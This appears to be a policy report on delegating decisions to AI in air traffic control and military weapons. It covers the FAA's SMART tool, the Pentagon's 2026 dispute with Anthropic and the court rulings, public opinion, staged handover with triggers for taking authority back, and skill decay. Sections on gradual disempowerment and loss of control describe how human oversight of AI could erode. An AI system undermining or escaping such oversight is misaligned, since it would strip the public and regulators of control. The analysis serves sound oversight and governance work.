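Alaska Airlines is an encouraging case. Since 2021 its dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground, have used software from Air Space Intelligence, the company that later won the SMART contract. The manager Bret Peyton says in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) that the dispatchers at first doubted the software was only an aid and worried it would "run rogue". They changed their minds fairly quickly once they saw its results. The company had also built the software with the airline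 from the start, and dispatchers could still choose another route.

This is a manager's account, and the airline's reported savings are hard to reconcile. The airline says the software saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. At the FAA's ratio for SMART, nearly 80 gallons for every 10 minutes, a million gallons corresponds to only about 2,100 hours. The dispatchers may still have been right to trust the software, but an agency that cites their experience should ask for the underlying data.

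The FAA gave SMART's users less opportunity to be won over in this way. Days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude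 and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, a term that Hegseth made standard for AI suppliers in January. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the company based its position on knowing how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess military operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

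The Pentagon held that the law and the government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also worried about operations in progress. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander in battle could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call.

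Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Citing media reports in the court record, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

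On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26.

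The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company that does business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, but on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

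Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March while the case continued, but the appeals court in Washington declined to do so in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, reports that the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war.

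| Question | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary, under a law that dates from 2010 | Anyone's manipulation of a product that could deny its use, whatever the motive, under a broader law of 2018 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violates free speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
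| Whether Anthropic deserved a hearing first | Yes | No, because the matter was urgent, and a later hearing made up for any error |
| Result | The court set aside the designation and barred several agencies from enforcing the bans | The other designation remains in force |

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. Undisputed evidence in California showed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The majority in Washington replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains, and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". That concern about depending on a supplier is fair, but it applies to every company that sells such models.

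Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a supplier who openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

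Both rulings remain in effect. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

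### Whether a supplier's refusal limits delegation

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven suggests that one company's refusal does not stop a military programme for long. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on software that identified objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. Other suppliers, above all Palantir, continued the work on Maven, and by 2026 it was proposing targets in Iran.

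Suppliers can block a handover only if every capable one refuses. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Their decisions aren't independent, though, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably made later refusals less likely. According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the full set of measures against Anthropic would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

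Many autonomous weapons, such as Phalanx, do not need a language model, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model in such a weapon, so Anthropic withheld permission for a possible future use rather than halting an existing one. A supplier has more power over a customer that depends on it alone, as the FAA may come to depend on Air Space Intelligence under its 12-year contract.

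A refusal can still influence lawmakers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the dispute to the Senate's draft rules on military AI, though Liang attributes Congress's interest more broadly to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy. If the rules become law, they will bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses, so no competitor could get around them by offering looser terms.

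The refusal is also evidence about the model's reliability. A company that stands to lose a large contract by calling its model unreliable deserves to be taken seriously, even though it may also gain a reputation for caution. The Pentagon could have tested the claim by publishing, or at least showing Congress, how often Claude and its competitors chose wrong targets in realistic trials. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons.

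### What the public accepts

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about the trend towards completely autonomous robotic weapons in war. By her count, 55 percent were opposed and 26 percent in favour. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and contrasted them with drones, whose targets people choose. Across the countries, 61 percent opposed using such weapons in war, 21 percent supported it and the rest were unsure. About two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill.

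A campaign against these weapons paid for the Ipsos survey, but the survey's result is close to Carpenter's. Neither question specified what the weapon would attack or what would happen without it. Someone who imagined a robot hunting people through a town might have answered differently if asked about a gun that shoots down missiles.

To test how much such details matter, Michael Horowitz described different circumstances to different groups of Americans in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and willingness to use the weapons rose when they would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another American experiment, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, found that attitudes also depended heavily on whether people believed the machine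 made fewer mistakes than a weapon under human control.

A government could therefore reduce public opposition by announcing that an enemy has such weapons or that its own are more accurate. Either claim might be true, but the public usually cannot check it because armed forces keep the evidence secret. Consent won this way could disappear after one well-publicised mistake.

Comparable surveys on AI in air traffic control appear to be scarce. The closest well-known poll is a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, in which 54 percent said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17 percent said they were likely to. These answers may not carry over to air traffic control, because passengers can see whether there is a pilot on board but not who or what is keeping the aircraft apart.

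After SMART launched in September 2026, Willis (2026), in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool*, collected alarmed social media posts, including a photographer's vow never to fly into Reagan National Airport again. Such posts are weak evidence of how most passengers feel, and some of the writers seemed to think that AI would be directing aircraft. Explaining the tool can ease concerns. Representative Don Beyer, who had doubts about the launch, said that a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of them, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. Other lawmakers urged the FAA to pause the tool, as Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports.

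### Promises that AI will only assist

Officials have mostly sought consent by promising that people will stay in charge. The FAA told Fortune (2026) that AI was "not a surrogate for human expertise", and officials said at SMART's launch that controllers could "heed or ignore" its recommendations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had already ruled out replacing controllers with AI.

These promises describe the present tool fairly well and make it easier to introduce, but they also restrict what officials can do later. Suppose that in 2032 a tested system separates aircraft more safely than people do. An official who wanted to use it would have to break a promise that controllers and passengers had relied on, and those groups might then distrust the evidence that the system is safer. The official would be tempted to keep calling the system advisory while giving it more power.

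A narrower promise would be more durable. The FAA could say that SMART cannot send a route to a pilot, and that the agency would consult controllers and airlines again before changing this. Supporters of automation could still make their case later, and opponents would know in advance when they could contest it.

### The November dispute over deciding and governing

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making to AI far more capable than themselves. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decision-making, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans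 in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The distinction is compatible with his position in February, when he objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons but did not claim that no machine ever could be.

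The distinction between tasks and judgements is useful, but many decisions involve both. Keeping two aircraft 5 miles apart is a task with a clear standard of success. When a storm halves an airport's capacity, deciding whose flights will wait also means choosing between the interests of airlines and passengers, so someone answerable to them should set the rule the software follows. Steering a missile to a vehicle that a commander has chosen is also a task. Deciding how many civilian deaths destroying that vehicle would justify is a judgement for which a government has to answer, and a more accurate missile does not remove the need for that judgement.

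## Handing over in stages and keeping the power to take it back

An institution can hand over a task in stages, even when the task has a clear standard of success. At each stage, the software does a little more and the institution collects evidence that the previous stage could not provide. A shadow trial, for example, cannot show whether people would accept the software's mistakes, because nobody acts on its decisions. The criteria below are proposals that draw on the tests and approval rules of both fields, not any regulator's policy.

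| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | Sign that should send it back | Who decides on moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Experts who don't know which decisions are the machine's rate them at least as safe as people's, in busy periods and bad weather or against decoys | Live results differ from the simulator's; return to simulation | Air traffic regulator or independent weapons testers |
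| Advice | People decide better with the software than without it, and reject planted errors | Users accept planted errors or stop reading the advice | The same |
| Action on approval | Reviewers catch nearly all planted errors at full workload | Reviews become shorter than the set minimum | The regulator, or the senior officials who review autonomous weapons |
| Action unless vetoed | Vetoes arrive in time, and staff pass surprise takeover drills | A veto comes too late, or staff fail a drill | The same |
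| Action alone within operating limits | No higher stage; permission expires unless fresh evidence supports renewal | An action outside the limits, or a large change in software, traffic or enemy tactics | The same officials, at each renewal |

The largest step is from a system that acts only when a person approves to one that acts unless a person vetoes, because this transfers authority to the machine. The managers who run the programme should not decide whether to take it. The FAA oversees itself, so an outside body should also examine its evidence.

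Moving back should be much easier than moving forward. A shift supervisor or a ship's captain should be able to return the system to an earlier stage immediately and explain later. In air traffic control, an unnecessary return usually causes only delay. During a missile attack, it could lead to the loss of the ship, so crews need to rehearse deciding when to do it.

It helps to choose the number of errors that will trigger a return before anyone has a reason to argue about it. If the software may give at most one unsafe instruction in 10,000, then 30,000 instructions without an unsafe one would show with 95 percent confidence that it meets that limit, by the formula for clean records (r ≈ 3/n). Software that only just met the limit would give about three unsafe instructions in the next 30,000, and would give eight or more only about 1 percent of the time, so eight is a reasonable trigger.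 A single instruction that nearly caused a collision should also trigger a return.

The safety case can supply other triggers for taking back authority. For Project Bluebird's simulator, Keane and colleagues use a method that records the assumptions behind each claim as well as the evidence. Suppose an approval assumes that pilots begin a turn within 20 seconds, and radar recordings then show that many take 40. The software should go back a stage even if it has not yet made a mistake.

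### How authority shifts without a decision

A system can also move up a stage without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a controller approves every instruction for one sector, 40 an hour, which allows 90 seconds for each. A colleague falls ill and the controller takes on a second, equally busy sector, which leaves 45 seconds. A supervisor lets the software send small speed changes without approval, for that night only, but the exemption stays in place all winter because the staff shortage continues. By spring the software has authority over some instructions, although no regulator has considered whether it should.

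Emergencies can do this faster. A base under drone attack has good reason to switch its defences to automatic, but someone has to remember to switch them back. Approval can also become routine with no change in the rules, as it did for the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept". Institutions can limit this drift by giving every exemption an expiry date and by regularly checking what really happens when the person does nothing.

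Budgets also determine how many people are available to check the software or take over from it. In May 2026, the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028* set a target of 12,563 controllers. Earlier plans had forecast a need for 14,633, according to *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (Tuquero, 2026). The FAA has cut the multiplier that allows for leave, training and other duties from 2.14 to 1.87. Applying the new multiplier to the old target gives about 12,800, so this change could explain most of the reduction.

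The plan relies on scheduling software that the FAA has not yet introduced, but the lower target does not assume that AI will control aircraft. Controllers spent about 4 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, and the agency wants to raise this to more than 5. It had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026. If they directed traffic for 4.6 hours a shift, they would do as much work as 12,563 controllers do at the current rate. That seems achievable, since the average in 2008 was nearly 4.7 hours.

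The union had no part in the plan and blames the present shortage on the FAA staffing model behind it. An independent committee had compared that model with one the union helped develop, and recommended the FAA's because it can forecast future needs. Michael McCormick, who worked on the union's preferred model, told Tuquero that the FAA would have to bargain with the union over schedule changes.

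If the scheduling tools perform worse than expected, the FAA says it can only reduce traffic or require more overtime. The overtime rate had already risen from 2.4 percent in 2008 to 7.3 percent in 2025. In those conditions, managers would be strongly tempted to let a tool act without approval. Shortages can also have causes unrelated to technology: GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) found that funding lapses and the pandemic reduced hiring and led more controllers to leave. A new controller can need more than two years to qualify fully, according to the FAA (2026), so an agency that cuts staff because it trusts its software cannot quickly reverse the cuts.

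American military officials are now under pressure to approve counter-drone weapons, partly because of how they must record delays and denials. In a memorandum dated November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports. They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against drones. The memorandum does not let machines decide when to fire, and drones over bases are a real danger. But if every refusal counts as a risk, officials may approve weapons they still doubt. Also recording approvals that later went wrong would balance this pressure.

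Approval can be faster without weaker checks. According to Vincent, the task force will also collect hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all to use under Hegseth's September memorandum. Reviewers could then spend their time on what is new about a weapon.

### Gradual disempowerment and a reply

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small handovers could add up to a permanent loss of human influence even if no AI seized power. They say governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and companies need their work. A government that no longer needed human taxpayers, officials and soldiers would have less reason to serve the public.

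Competition would drive the change, because a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. People might notice and still fail to stop it. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

Part of this argument applies to air traffic control. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill because they expect a machine to take it over, and the resulting shortage makes the machine necessary. An agency that closed its training academy because it expected automated sectors in ten years would by then have to use them, however badly they worked. The FAA is still investing in human controllers. It hired 2,028 trainees in the 2025 financial year, the most since 2008, and plans to hire more in each of the next three years.

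Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that loss-of-control scenarios include only the feedback that makes the loss worse. They leave out how people organise, resist and change the rules, which can slow, split or reverse a trend. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička still expects the approach of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict.

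Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Controllers, lawmakers and Anthropic all objected to particular handovers or to the way officials made them, and some of their objections may become law. But SMART went into national use, and the Pentagon found another supplier. Opposition can reverse a handover only while enough trained people remain to take the work back.

### Twelve aircraft or twenty

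Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft in a certain sector, and automation raises that to 20. If the software fails when the sector is full, the controller suddenly has eight aircraft too many. The usual response to a staff shortage is to reduce the number of flights because, as Georgia Tech explains, someone who normally watches 10 flights cannot watch 20. During the shortage of November 2025, the FAA ordered cuts at 40 airports that were to grow from 4 to 10 percent within a week. The U.S. Department of Transportation paused the increases when staffing improved. When software fails, there is no time to cut flights this way, because the 20 aircraft are already in the air.

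The length of the overload depends on how soon new arrivals stop and how quickly the aircraft already in the sector leave it. For *N* aircraft, spaced evenly:

minutes above the human limit = minutes to stop arrivals + (*N* − 12) × crossing time ÷ *N*

If the software fails while a sector holds 20 aircraft, and controllers can handle only 12 without it, they have 8 too many. If aircraft take 15 minutes to cross the sector and the neighbouring sectors need 5 minutes to stop sending more, the overload lasts 5 + (8 × 15 ÷ 20) = 11 minutes. The software's last instructions would have to keep all the aircraft apart for that long without correction. If tests show that the traffic stays safe for only 8 minutes, the sector should hold no more than 15 aircraft. If it stays safe for only 5, the limit is still 12 and automation has added no capacity. An agency should therefore limit a sector to the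 number of aircraft that can be kept safe after a failure, even if the software can handle more when it works.

This calculation also assumes that the neighbouring sectors can hold the aircraft they would have sent. If those sectors run the same software and it fails everywhere at once, they will also have more aircraft than they can handle.

If the software failed, a second controller held in reserve could take 10 of the sector's 20 aircraft, leaving 10 for the first. The reserve would have to be in the building, qualified on that sector and able to understand the traffic within minutes. Ten sectors could share one or two reserves if their systems failed separately. If one fault can stop all ten, the centre needs ten reserves, or 20 controllers in total. Without the software, 17 controllers could handle the same 200 aircraft at up to 12 each. In that case automation would not save staff,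 though it might still shorten routes or prevent errors.

### Two failures that did not involve AI

The British flight-planning failure of August 28, 2023, shows how quickly capacity can disappear. According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), it began with a correctly completed flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same three-letter code as Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut itself down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down, so both systems were lost within about 20 seconds.

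The software had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination came up. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while a normal busy hour brought up to 800. The centre at Prestwick had terminals too, but nobody there had learned to enter complete plans. Engineers took more than four hours to call the manufacturer, which then found the solution in about 30 minutes. No safety incidents were reported, because flow managers cut the number of flights. But the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

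NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to do 80 percent of the software's work by hand. On cost alone, hiring them might be worthwhile if such a failure happened more than once every seven to nine years. But NATS argued that so much manual entry would cause dangerous errors, and the reviewers agreed that the hiring was not justified. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reports that the organisations concerned have completed all 34 of the review's recommendations or made them part of their normal work.

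In the United States, the network fault of November 13, 2026, began while technicians were installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after a failed attempt in October. Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line, setting off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The contractor L3Harris instead blames two incompatible types of router, Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports. Duffy told senators that inadequate monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

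Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, at times on both the main and backup lines. The FAA stopped departures until the network was stable. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* says about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and all landed safely, because controllers still had some working radar and radio.

The British failure occurred in software following rules that programmers had written, and the American one in network equipment, so neither was a failure of AI. In both cases, the backup was vulnerable to the same fault as the main system, and safety depended on cutting traffic to a level that people could manage. Automated sectors with 20 aircraft each would have made the American failure harder to handle, because software, like controllers, needs radar to locate aircraft and a data link or radio to instruct them.

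### How quickly unused skills fade

Experts kept in reserve can lose their skills. NATS told the CAA review that keeping a specialist engineer on site at all times would take 102 more staff. NATS doubted it could keep the extra engineers expert, because its specialists learn by working on projects and these engineers would mostly be on standby.

Some skills may fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancerous. Before the change, doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22 percent among patients they examined without AI. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

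Over longer periods the losses can be large. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 earlier articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put an average performer below roughly 92 percent of the original group.

The type of skill also matters. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Controllers' work is mostly mental, so their skills may fade in the same way, though none of these studies tested controllers.

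The most direct remedy is for controllers to work by hand regularly, but this reduces capacity. If each controller runs the sector by hand for one shift in five, with a limit of 12 aircraft on those shifts instead of 20, the average limit falls to (4 × 20 + 12) ÷ 5 = 18.4, a loss of 8 percent. Controllers can also use simulators to practice sudden takeovers, which would be too dangerous to stage with real traffic. An agency could adjust the amount of manual work according to how well controllers do in those drills.

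### Taking authority back from a weapon

A controller can take back a sector from the AI as long as the radio works, but an armed force may have no contact with a weapon it wants to stop. Engineers therefore have to build limits into the weapon before launch.

A short time limit reduces what can go wrong. Suppose civilian vehicles come down a road at random, two an hour on average. A drone allowed to search the road for an hour has an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one, compared with 28 percent for a drone allowed ten minutes. Limits on area work only if the drone knows where it is, and an enemy who jams satellite navigation may make it cross the boundary. A time limit still restricts how far it can stray, to 30 kilometres in ten minutes for a drone flying at 50 metres per second.

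Recalling a weapon requires a radio link and a message that the enemy cannot imitate, since a forged recall could disarm a whole force. If the enemy jams the link, the recall never arrives. A safer design makes permission expire, so that the weapon attacks only if it has received a valid authorisation within, say, the last five minutes. However, the enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the link.

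How a weapon should respond to losing contact depends on its task. A drone could finish an attack on a target its pilot has already marked, but it should not keep searching for a target. A ship's missile defence should keep working if the ship loses contact with headquarters, because the crew on board can still switch it off.

The law on mines has long required some weapons to deactivate themselves. A 1907 Hague convention allows drifting sea mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Under rules agreed in 1996, anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism that works within 30 days in at least 90 percent of cases. They must also have a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. At that standard, as many as 10 mines out of 10,000 could still kill someone, so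 troops need to record where they leave such weapons.

Withdrawing a whole type of weapon is harder than stopping flights if an enemy keeps its own. The FAA could stop departures on November 13 because no opponent would exploit the pause, but an army that grounded its autonomous drones could still be attacked by the enemy's.

Staffing makes it harder still to take authority back from the AI. Suppose 50 people supervise 1,000 autonomous drones. If each drone needs at least three people under human control, flying them all at once would take 3,000 people or more. An army that had stopped training pilots could not find that many people in the middle of a war.

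The army could still go back one stage instead of giving up the drones. Software could continue to steer them while people marked each target, or commanders could use them only where there were no civilians. Fewer drones would fly, but the army would not be defenceless. Keeping some pilots in training during peacetime would make it possible to go back a stage.

A command that is winning battles with a weapon may be slow to withdraw it if the weapon's mistakes mostly kill foreign civilians. Someone outside that command should therefore also have the power to suspend the weapon.
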